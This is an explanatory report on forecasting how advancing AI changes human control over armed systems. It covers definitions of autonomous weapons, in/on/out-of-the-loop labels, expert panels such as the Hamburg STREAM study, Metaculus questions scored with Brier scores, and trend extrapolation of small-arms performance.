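# Forecasting how advancing AI affects human control over armed systems

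## What is being forecast: weapons, human control and advancing AI

Forecasting human control over armed systems means predicting how progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will change people's role in decisions to use weapons. Defence ministries make such predictions when they plan what to buy, diplomats when they argue about how urgent a treaty is, and researchers and campaigners when they warn of machines that choose whom to attack. An armed system is a weapon together with the sensors, software, communications and people that direct it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind one small attack drone in the war in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides to strike. AI can take over part of any of these jobs, so a forecast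 has to specify which part it means.

Military AI ranges from models trained for one task, such as recognizing tanks in pictures, to general-purpose AI, meaning today's large language models and the agents built on them. Vendors already advertise language models to military staffs for writing briefings and reports. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examine military uses one by one, from facial recognition to aircraft maintenance, and conclude that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to the next. Forecasts about one system often don't apply to the next either. Better language models may speed up a headquarters a good deal but do little, at least directly, to help a drone's camera and chip tell a truck from an ambulance.

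### Autonomy belongs to functions, not to machines

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which is due for an update under a presidential order of June 2026. *Rolling text* (2025) gives a similar definition. It comes from the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that discusses "lethal autonomous weapons systems" under a United Nations weapons convention. In that text, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

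The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no definition of autonomous weapons has international agreement, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees confusion over definitions behind the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. Some definitions are much stricter than the American one. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, seems to require something close to general AI. Autonomous weapons may never have existed under the British definition, although armies have had them for decades under the American one.

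Both the American and the UN wording describe the tasks a weapon performs without specifying its technology, so even a landmine with no computer qualifies. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the landmine an autonomous weapon in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) because a person decides where to lay it, and after that it explodes under whoever steps on it. Critics think the American definition is too broad for a similar reason, since it might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. The Department of Defense avoids part of this problem by excluding mines from its directive. A weapon can be autonomous without AI, but AI changes how many kinds of target it can tell apart, and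 how long and how far it can search for them.

Warships carry air-defence guns, such as the American Phalanx, that combine a radar, a computer and a rapid-firing cannon. In automatic mode, the gun detects an incoming missile, classes it as a threat and fires, while the crew watches and can halt it. In manual mode, a sailor has to fire the same gun. The Department of Defense calls the automatic version an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. It exempts such a gun from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, as long as the gun defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and targets objects rather than people.

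With terminal guidance, the pilot of a small attack drone flies it toward a vehicle and marks the target, then software steers the last stretch so that the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. Wood and colleagues describe a module for this "last mile" sold by the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones. Because a person picked the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the American rules. The same is true if an operator sends a drone against a particular formation of tanks, which the directive calls a "specific target group". But if the operator sends it against any tank of a given model, the operator has not selected a specific target group, and the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. A software update could therefore change a drone from semi-autonomous to autonomous without changing its appearance.

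Target-recommendation programs do not fire weapons. Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used, gives each person in its database a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media links and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion program, Gospel, looks for buildings and infrastructure to target. Israel maintains that a person approves every strike. On that account, both are decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action and leave the formal decision to a person, although the programs do much of the selecting.

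Bondar and Mande at CSIS therefore want the American definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, wherever it runs. The same problem has come up in the UN negotiations. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, warned that the phrase "an integrated combination" could imply a single physical unit, when in practice the functions may be in several places. Israel's delegate, by contrast, worried that "functionally integrated" might cover too much, according to a United Nations transcript.

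### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it keeps operating after activation with nobody in a position to intervene.

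The loop labels are handy but often fit badly. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar emissions, can circle for up to two and a half hours after launch. WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021) uses it as an example of a weapon that falls between the categories. The person who launches it sets the terms of the attack but may not know what it will hit, or when. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that other munitions can shift between human-authorised and machine-executed modes depending on the mission, so a loop label describes them only at one moment. The labels also leave out how much the person knows. A pilot who has watched a vehicle for ten minutes and an analyst who approves a name from a list after a glance are both classed as in the loop.

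### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Two rival phrases are used to set the standard for how much human involvement is enough. Campaigners and many governments use "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack it, and treats the substance of the idea as more important than the exact term. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which dates from the first version of the directive, in 2012, and was kept unchanged in the 2023 revision. Paul Scharre, who annotated the new text for the think tank CNAS (2023), calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

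The difference between judgment and control matters in practice. A commander can exercise judgment before an attack by choosing the weapon, the area and the hour, even if nobody looks at the individual target, while control suggests that a person still directs the attack while it is under way. The main attraction of the American wording is that it adapts to circumstances, since a rule that a person must approve every shot could leave a ship defenceless against a salvo of missiles. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity, and the wording gives forecasters no way to tell when a level of judgment has stopped being appropriate.

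"Meaningful" is hardly more precise. In *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) analysed 43 documents, most of them from the UN expert meetings of 2018, and sorted the values at stake into more than twenty categories, including explainability, trust and time. The UN text combines the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates have kept adjusting the wording. In a United Nations transcript, Greece accepts "control and human judgment" although it preferred the earlier version. The phrase binds nobody so far, and the November 2026 talks ended in an agreement to hold more talks (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

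### The parts of control that an observer could check

For forecasting, a more useful definition of human control is people's ability to understand, decide on, limit and stop a use of force, in practice and not only on paper. That ability can be divided into parts that an outsider could in principle check.

One part of human control is information, because a person who cannot see what the machine detected can only agree or guess. The Department of Defense requires interfaces that trained operators readily understand and that give feedback on the system's status. An observer would check whether the screen shows the video and the chance of error or just a box around a vehicle. An earlier UN draft called on states to make the effects of these weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use. Negotiators deleted the passage, and Human Rights Watch wants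 it restored.

The easiest part of human control to measure is time, in seconds, between an alert and the deadline for a decision. But the text of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) contains no minimum time.

Authority to refuse is harder to observe. An operator may be formally allowed to reject a proposal but be under pressure from a commander not to. Refusal rates help show this, especially for proposals that later turned out to be wrong. An operator who rejects none of those has little control, whatever the formal rules. Causes include pressure from above and automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The UN text urges states to reduce this bias "as much as possible".

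The ability to stop an attack depends partly on whether an abort command reaches the weapon, how fast it arrives, and what happens if the signal is jammed. It also depends on choices made before launch. The GGE on LAWS lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and mechanisms by which a weapon destroys or deactivates itself. These can matter more than a radio link. For example, a munition that nobody can recall, but that shuts itself down after twenty minutes over an empty stretch of sea, arguably leaves humans more control than a recallable one over a town where the signal keeps dropping.

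After a strike, accountability is visible in a named person responsible for it, a log from which others can reconstruct it, and an inquiry if it goes wrong. Accountability alone is weak evidence of human control. Someone who formally approves each attack but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome has only nominal control, yet will still be named in the log. Riebe and colleagues cite earlier work on this mismatch between authority and responsibility.

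### From capability to fielding to control

A weapon that can act alone may never enter service, and one that enters service may stay under firm control. Forecasts therefore have to follow a chain. A capability forecast predicts what a system will be able to do by a given date. A fielding forecast predicts that armed forces will buy, deploy and use that capability. A control forecast predicts how much human control will remain once it is in use. Each depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply:

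P(control lost) = P(capability) × P(fielding | capability) × P(control lost | fielding)

The upright bar means "given". With invented figures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.135. Mistaking the 0.9 for the chance of losing control would overstate that chance almost sevenfold. The formula covers only one route to losing control. People can also lose control through a program that recommends targets, even in a force that owns no autonomous weapons, and that route needs its own chain of probabilities.

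Suppose a drone can find vehicles by itself, but its operator must confirm each strike. The capability question is how reliably its software finds vehicles in different terrain and weather, and when an enemy uses camouflage and decoys. Engineers can answer much of this on a test range.

Whether the drone is fielded depends on money, training, the troops' trust and the rules. Under the American directive, the confirmation step makes the drone semi-autonomous and so exempts it from senior review, but only if its makers don't intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. If they leave in a setting that skips the confirmation, senior officials will normally have to approve the drone before formal development and again before fielding. The confirmation step therefore saves the buyer paperwork, which is a reason to expect it on the drone however well it works as a safeguard.

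If an army buys the drone, an operator with one aircraft, a clear picture and a minute to look can make a real decision about whether to confirm an attack. If the same operator has a dozen aircraft, pressing the button may become a reflex. When jamming cuts the link, the drone either abandons the attack or continues without an answer, and whoever chose that setting decided in advance how much confirmation mattered. The drone's capability and the formal rule are the same in all these cases, but forecasts of human control could differ widely.

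### Technology readiness levels

For the capability link, engineers can measure progress with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA began developing in the 1970s and defence ministries later adopted. At TRL 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At TRL 4, the components work together in a laboratory. A prototype works in a realistic setting at TRL 6 and in an operational setting at TRL 7. At TRL 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at TRL 9 it has proven itself in operation. The vehicle-finding drone might reach TRL 4 when its software handles recorded video, TRL 6 when a prototype picks out vehicles on a test range, and TRL 9 only after successful use in war.

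The steps on the TRL scale differ in time and cost, so a system's level can't be used to predict when it will reach the next one. A level also applies only to a particular use in a particular place, which makes levels hard to assign to AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forest that misidentifies vehicles in desert. A drone with that fault could be at TRL 9 in one country and several levels lower in another. Its level would also need to be reassessed after the model was retrained. The Department of Defense requires a new review when the algorithms, targets or surroundings of an approved autonomous weapon change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. The scale also doesn't measure human control, so even a landmine, which can detonate without an operator's decision, is at TRL 9.

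### Turning a worry into a question that someone can score

A resolution criterion is the observable event that settles whether a forecast came true. A good one specifies the event, the deadline, the evidence that counts and who decides in doubtful cases. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Each statement may be true under some definition of "autonomous", but without a resolution criterion, forecasters on opposite sides would both claim to be right. They could at least define "fielding" as operational use, which the American directive distinguishes from testing, exercises or experiments.

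"Will humans lose control of weapons by 2035?" is a natural thing to ask, and nobody could score the answer. "Humans" might mean operators, commanders or governments. "Weapons" takes in pistols and nuclear missiles. "Lose control" could mean one runaway drone or a slow slide into nominal approval across a whole army, and someone will object that landmines settled the matter long ago. A version that people can score has to follow the chain. For the vehicle-finding drone it might look like this:

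| Link | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2033, will a drone with its radio link cut find at least 90% of the vehicles on terrain absent from its training data, with at most one false alarm in twenty detections? | Published results of a government test |
| Fielding | If so, will at least two of the United States, China and Russia have such a drone in operational use by the end of 2034, with an operator confirming each strike? | Official statements or purchase records; trials and exercises do not count |
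| Control | If so, will operators in at least one of those forces, during 2035, take a median of under ten seconds to confirm a strike and reject fewer than one in ten mistaken proposals? | An official audit, or logs that a panel named in advance accepts as genuine |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and choosing them is part of the work. If no drone passes the test, forecasters' answers to the questions on fielding and control are not scored. The control question is the one most people care about and the hardest to settle, because armies are readier to announce tests and purchases than to release records of who rejected what, and how fast. A forecaster can replace it with a question about something more visible, such as whether a published rule requires an operator to confirm each strike. That question is easy to score, but it counts nominal control as real control.

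## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Armies rarely publish records of how their operators decide, so people who want to forecast human control often start by asking experts. In structured elicitation, every expert answers the same questions on the same scales, so a researcher can compare and average the answers. In a forecasting tournament, participants estimate the probability that an event will happen by a set date, and the organisers score the estimates afterwards. This works mostly for questions about the next few months or years. Researchers can ask a panel about the more distant future, such as whether people will still control targeting in 2040, but nobody may ever be able to grade the answers.

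### How the Hamburg panel worked

In *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) describe a panel they ran at a peace research institute in Hamburg with funding from the German Foreign Office. In autumn 2021 they paid thirty specialists in technology and security to score twelve emerging technologies. Four were military uses of AI, and the others included hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and synthetic biology. Experts could skip a technology they didn't feel able to judge, but the team looked for people comfortable judging at least five.

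Favaro and colleagues adapted STREAM (Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation, and Adoption Methodology), a method from the American research organisation RAND. Analysts first used it in transport, where experts scored both the likely impact of an innovation and the difficulty of putting it to use. Favaro and colleagues focused more on impact than on feasibility, which would matter most for forecasting deployment.

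The experts received 54 questions about each technology. In nine, they estimated its technology readiness level (TRL) in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040. In six, they wrote down the main barriers and drivers in each country. In the other 39, they scored its consequences from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent") and could explain the score. Most of these came in pairs, with one question about how much the technology could improve something and the other about how much it could make the same thing worse. An expert could score both high, for example if software could help in one setting and do harm in another.

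Favaro and colleagues grouped the consequences under three outcomes. Arms race stability means states have no incentive to build more or better nuclear weapons, and crisis stability means they have no incentive to use them first in a crisis. "Humanitarian principles" covers the legal and moral rules on the use of force, such as the duty to tell civilians from combatants.

Questions 3.7a and 3.7b, under the humanitarian heading, cover human control. In 3.7a the experts scored how far a technology could help states and armed groups keep "meaningful human control" over what their own forces target, and in 3.7b how far it could hinder them. Few surveys address human control so directly. But the form doesn't define "meaningful", and the last section showed how much people disagree about the word. Two experts could both have answered 3 when one was thinking of an operator approving each target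 and the other of a commander choosing the area and the hour.

### What the panel expected of military AI

The panel expected "AI for weapons and effects" to weaken arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles. It expected "AI for C4ISR" to strengthen both kinds of stability but weaken humanitarian principles. C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, so this category is roughly software that gathers and sorts information and recommends what to do.

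In their comments on AI weapons, experts worried about flawed targeting data, bias against some ethnic groups, and a loss of meaningful human control over key military decisions. Some added that governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. A minority hoped that more precise targeting would protect civilians. Several doubted that the weapons would perform as well as their advocates expect.

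On C4ISR, the experts reasoned that a clearer picture of events could prevent accidental escalation in a crisis and help soldiers spot civilians. They also feared that operators would accept the machine's output uncritically, and that shorter decision times would push leaders to strike before they lost the chance. The same software could therefore give people more information but less time. A single score for its effect on human control requires weighing one against the other, and the right balance surely differs between a planning cell with an afternoon to decide and a missile crew with twenty seconds.

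The categories don't match the distinctions that matter most for control. The Hamburg team put "decision support for targeting" under weapons, alongside systems that strike by themselves, and put recommended courses of action under C4ISR. A program such as Lavender could fit either heading, so the panel's more favorable judgment of C4ISR can't be read as a judgment of decision-support systems in general.

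A technology could be rated as weakening humanitarian principles even if the experts expected people to keep control of it, because only two of the eighteen scored questions in the humanitarian part of the form concern human control. The other sixteen cover subjects including civilian protection, treaties and the difficulty of tracing an attack to its author. The main findings include experts' comments on human control but no separate figure for it.

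The experts expected all twelve technologies to reach the top readiness band, TRL 7 to 9, in all three countries by 2040, and about half of them to reach it by 2030. These scores mix capability with fielding. In the instructions, TRL "refers to the adoption and application of this technology by the armed forces", which is closer to fielding. An expert who thought that China could build a weapon by 2030 but wouldn't buy it had no obvious way to record that, so readers can't separate the two judgments afterwards.

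### Sorting the technologies by computer

The team then looked for technologies with similar scores, using a procedure called k-means clustering. It treats each technology as a point whose coordinates are its average scores, 48 of them in this case. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres at random, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. In effect it tries to make this sum small:

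Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, and the inner sum runs over the points x in that cluster.

The five-cluster analysis grouped AI for weapons with AI for C4ISR and AI for cyber operations. It grouped AI for information warfare with hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and directed energy weapons such as lasers. Synthetic biology had its own cluster. Favaro and colleagues conclude that technologies with little in common technically can have similar effects, so diplomats who regulate them one at a time may miss the combined danger.

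That is a reasonable warning for arms control, but the clusters are of little help with human control. Twelve points in 48 dimensions are weak evidence for any grouping. The authors judged the clusters reasonably compact using two statistical checks, but acknowledged that they settled on five clusters partly by trial and error. The AI cluster also combines weapons with C4ISR, although the panel reached different verdicts on the two.

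### Reasons for caution about the panel

Favaro and colleagues discuss most of the panel's weaknesses themselves. They suspect that the form's 2040 end date anchored the estimates. People tend to stay close to any figure in front of them, and panelists may have inferred that things should be finished by 2040. A form that ended in 2060 might have produced later dates.

The experts also disagreed more about the present than about the future for almost every technology, even though the present should be easier to assess. This is probably partly because the scale stops at 9. Two experts may disagree about whether a Russian system is at level 5 or level 8 today and still both give it a 9 for 2040. The experts agreed completely about AI for cyber operations in 2030 and 2040, but this kind of agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

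All thirty panellists came from Western Europe and North America, and the authors found them through their own professional networks. The authors note that the panel tended to rate American gains as stabilising and Russian or Chinese progress as dangerous. Chinese officers might have reversed some of those scores.

The number of judges per technology is also smaller than it looks. An expert who scored everything would have given 576 scores. The team had about 8,000 scores, equal to about fourteen complete sets, so the average technology had roughly fourteen judges.

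The panel finished before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it could not take into account two later developments. Jamming has given both armies a strong reason to let drones finish attacks by themselves, and sanctions have made it harder for Russia to get parts. The panel's scores are best read as a record of what Western specialists worried about in 2021, and the paper describes them as perceptions rather than objective reality.

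Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, has since asked about control more directly, surveying policymakers, military planners and technical experts about timelines and the probability of losing control as armed forces adopt more advanced AI. Military planners know more than academics about budgets and doctrine, which should help them forecast when systems will be fielded. But they may be slower to admit that their own institution could lose control of its systems.

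### Delphi rounds and NATO's trend reports

The Hamburg experts each gave their scores alone and only once. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round.

Suppose ten experts estimate how many seconds an operator will typically have to confirm a drone strike in 2035, and their answers run from 3 to 60. The organiser sends everyone the median and the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and asks the experts outside that range for their reasons. The expert who answered 60 was thinking of a slow drone circling a road, and the one who answered 3 was thinking of drones that shoot down other drones. In the second round both estimate the time for the same weapon, and the spread shrinks.

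Here the convergence is a real gain, because the experts had been answering different questions. But answers also converge when people dislike standing out, even anonymously, and an organiser who looks only at the numbers can't tell which has happened. The experts' written reasons are often more useful than the final median. The Hamburg team later brought its experts together in four small groups to collect comments on the preliminary results, rather than to run a second round of scoring.

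NATO relies more on synthesis than on scores. For *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, Reding and Eaton (2020) drew on published futures studies, workshops, and a NATO network of more than 6,000 scientists and engineers. Of the eight technology areas they identified, they judged that five (data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics) were already causing major disruption to military capabilities or would do so within five to ten years. They expected this to take ten to twenty years for the other three, which were quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials.

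NATO has published newer editions, but the 2020 forecast is useful because the period it gives for AI and autonomy, 2025 to 2030, has begun. It is still hard to grade. The war in Ukraine can be cited as evidence that the forecast was right, but it is hard to imagine events that would have refuted it, since disruption already under way in 2020 also counts. Reding and Eaton wrote that they were not trying to predict the future in detail, and they warned that a technology inside one of the eight areas may develop differently from the area as a whole. A forecast that autonomy will be disruptive fairly soon may be enough for a planner deciding where to spend research money, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether an operator will still be able to refuse a strike.

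### Breaking a big question into small ones

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has long argued that subject experts forecast political events poorly, and Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for panels like theirs. Tetlock also helped develop an alternative through the Good Judgment Project, which he co-founded and which won a forecasting tournament funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services. He and two co-authors pointed out that a tournament question precise enough to score is usually too small to matter much to a policymaker. His remedy was to ask clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one.

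*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes a simplified version tried at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The project, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) defines the project's terms. A scenario is a picture of the world three to seven years ahead. A predictor is a sign that the world is moving toward that scenario, and a metric is something that can be counted over the next three to eighteen months as a proxy for the predictor.

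One of Foretell's scenarios for 2025 had rising tension between the United States and China and an AI industry dependent on defence money. Rising tension was one predictor, and trade between the two countries was one of its metrics. A computer projected the trade figures forward from past data. The forecasters, who had seen the same data, predicted $505 billion for 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. To judge how surprising that gap was, Page and colleagues divided it by the projection's confidence interval, meaning the range that past ups and downs would lead one to expect:

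trend departure = gap between crowd and projection ÷ confidence interval = 142 ÷ 156 ≈ 0.9

They did the same for visas for Chinese citizens with exceptional abilities (1.1), American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0). The unweighted average is about 0.6, so the crowd expected more tension than the trend implied. The average rose to 0.8 when the authors gave trade half the weight and the flights a tenth. They advised against combining the predictors into one figure for a whole scenario, at least until they had more metrics, because the errors would grow faster than the insight.

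CSET later checked the first sixteen metric questions to resolve and found early signs that the crowd could spot departures from a trend. The sample was small, and all the questions were short-term.

An analyst could build a similar cluster for human control. The scenario might be that nominal control has become normal in the US armed forces by 2032, and predictors could include more drones per operator and less time per decision. Finding suitable metrics would be harder, because the method needs past values to project forward. Such series exist for budgets and contracts, and Foretell's own defence metrics were counts of AI research contracts and grants. More contracts make a capability more likely, and perhaps its fielding too, but they are almost no evidence of whether an operator can refuse a strike. The obvious metric for that is the share of mistaken proposals that operators reject,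 but no army publishes such a series. A cluster made only of available numbers would therefore measure spending more than control.

### Brier scores

Tournament organisers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Two resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, serve as examples. In *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm …?* (2021), the crowd put a 78% chance on the United States declaring that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, which it did in October 2022, so the forecast scores about 0.05. In *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?* (2015), the crowd gave a 17% chance that the society would take a position. It did not, so the forecast scores about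 0.03.

78%, and it happened: (0.78 − 1)² = 0.048

17%, and it did not happen: (0.17 − 0)² = 0.029

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time, so both forecasts were good ones.

The square gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best choice is p = q. A forecaster whose belief is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting it honestly and 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%.

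A low score can still mislead, because anyone can get one by forecasting that unlikely treaties will not be signed next month. Comparisons are therefore fair only between people who answered the same questions. It also takes many questions to learn whether events that a crowd gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the share of 25 such events that happened would typically differ from 80% by about eight percentage points through chance alone. Far fewer than 25 public questions about autonomous weapons have resolved.

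### Questions about autonomous weapons

In 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous … weapon systems?* (2025) was May 2031. The middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from April 2029 to July 2037, and 7.4% of it lay beyond January 2050. Only seventeen people had contributed. Reports from the war in Ukraine seem to conflict with their date. According to Vision of Humanity, Russia, a G-20 member, has already fielded fully autonomous combat drones, along with munitions that identify targets without a human operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) considers it possible that fully autonomous weapons have appeared in combat in a limited form. If those drones count, the event came years before the crowd's median. The forecasters may have predicted too late a date, or they may have used a stricter definition of "fully autonomous". The two CSIS authors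 in the last section ran into the same ambiguity.

In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty …?* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons before 2031, down from 11% in late 2024. A treaty suits a forecasting tournament because a signature is public and has a date. Whether a country signs is only a rough guide to human control, since it could refuse and still keep its operators firmly in charge.

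The crowd has also been too hopeful about voluntary restraint. In the summer of 2018, Metaculus user Anthony posted *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge …?*, a question about promises not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six companies to make the pledge, but two had done so by November.

The Metaculus question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* drew more forecasters than any of these, and its 124 participants put the probability at 38%. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, reports in *What happens when war gets automated?* that the question resolved "no" in January 2025, which gives a Brier score of 0.144. It considered the outcome close because small drones that hunt people had by then become common in Ukraine. That is fair as a point about capability, but killing soldiers at the front is not assassination, and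 the forecasters were right to lean toward "no".

The site's most alarming forecast is about "slaughterbots", the campaigners' name for such drones. In October 2025 the crowd gave an 80% chance that they would kill at least fifty people outside a military conflict by 2035, and Founders Pledge later quoted 75%. This forecast is about gangs, terrorists and perhaps police forces. It could come true without any army loosening its control over weapons, so it is not evidence that armies are losing control.

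In January 2022, CSET moved Foretell into INFER, a larger government-support programme that later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative and has now closed, leaving a read-only archive. The initiative had a more careful question, *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone …?* Forecasters estimated how likely the United States was to acknowledge, within a year, using such a drone to attack a person. The organisers used the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, which is close to the American one, and required that the drone had operated autonomously during the attack. That requirement deals with the problem of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can fly itself or take orders from a pilot, because it remained unclear which mode was used in an earlier attack.

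Under the question's careful wording, a "yes" required an official statement, so a secret strike would have counted as a "no". The answers are also of little help. For late 2021, the archived page shows a crowd forecast of exactly 0% for "yes", which is too round a number to trust, and the organisers suspended the parent question.

### When the outcome stays secret

Secrecy is such a common obstacle that forecasters sometimes account for it in the question. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked a team from the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters how likely the United States and China each were to make a neural network an essential part of a nuclear command system by January 2028. The answer would depend on credible public reports available by 2038. A neural network that cleaned up noisy signals would count, and so would one that selected targets.

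The median answers were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. It would be easy to conclude that the forecasters thought the United States more likely to do it. In fact they thought China more likely, because China had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems in the way. One forecaster's figures show how that can happen:

United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21

China: 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11

In each line, the first number is the chance that the country does it and the second is the chance that the public finds out. China's total is lower only because the public is less likely to find out. The same problem affects comparisons of human control between open and closed countries. A forecast that more American operators than Chinese ones will be found to have only nominal control might only reflect the fact that American auditors publish their findings.

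The same team also forecast when the United States and China would first deploy an armed unmanned boat outside tests and exercises. Its median dates were September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. Some forecasters suspected that both countries had already done so secretly. Remote-controlled boats also counted, so even a correct date would be weak evidence about autonomy and weaker evidence about human control.

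These questions cover fielding, treaties, promises and killings. None of them covers how long an operator will have to decide or how often operators will reject a mistaken proposal. The Hamburg panel addressed human control in questions 3.7a and 3.7b, but in a form that nobody can score.

### AI systems as forecasters

Software can make forecasts too. *Forecasting Future World Events* (2022) introduced a test that asks language models thousands of questions from past tournaments. To keep the models from looking up the answers, the test gave them only news articles that people could have read at the time. The models did far worse than human experts, but that result applies only to models from 2022.

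The main benefit of automated forecasting for armed systems is likely to be volume. Page and colleagues thought that Foretell would need many more metrics and forecasters to reach its potential, but it is hard to keep large numbers of people interested in forecasting Pentagon contract data. AI forecasters could update hundreds of such estimates every day at little cost. Researchers could also ask them the same question in ten slightly different wordings to see how much a forecast such as "May 2031" depends on the meaning of "fully autonomous".

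But a good record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence that a forecaster, human or AI, can predict 2040. AI forecasters also work from the same public record as everyone else, which doesn't include the logs needed to settle questions about human control. However often an AI system updated its forecast, someone at Metaculus would still have to decide whether Russia's drones meet the G-20 question's criteria.

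## Extending trends in AI and weapon performance

Forecasters can also start from past measurements and extend the trend. Trend extrapolation has four steps: choose a measure, fit a curve to its past values, extend the curve to a future date, and state how wrong the answer could be. The usual first choice is an exponential curve, on which the measure doubles at regular intervals:

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

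Here y₀ is today's value, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the scale multiplies the value by the same amount, this curve is a straight line, which is easy to extend. Finding a measure is harder, because no army publishes a long data series on human control. Forecasters instead extend trends in what weapons or AI models can do, so even their long-range results are forecasts of capability rather than human control.

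### Eight centuries of small arms

In *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), Kott, Perconti and Leslie of the US Army's research laboratory applied the method to infantry weapons, using data they gathered on more than 120 bows, crossbows, muskets and rifles, mostly European and American. No single property improved steadily over the centuries, so they combined four into an index: muzzle velocity (V, in metres per second), effective range (D, in metres), projectile mass (M, in kilograms) and rate of fire (R, in shots per minute).

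log(index) = −5.96 + 2.0 log V + 2.35 log D + 0.61 log M + 0.39 log R

The logarithms are to base 10, so one extra point means a tenfold increase. On the paper's data, a longbow from 1180 scores about 1.5, a Brown Bess musket from 1722 about 3.0 and an M27 assault rifle from 2008 about 6.0. The authors fitted the weights and the curve together, so the index is regular partly by design. They preferred this curve, which rises faster than an exponential:

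log(index) = 1.0 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

The curve fits the data closely (R² = 0.955, where 1 would be perfect). It gives 6.97 for 2050, compared with 6.18 for the best weapon in the data. The forecast gain is therefore about 0.8, roughly a sixfold increase in the index.

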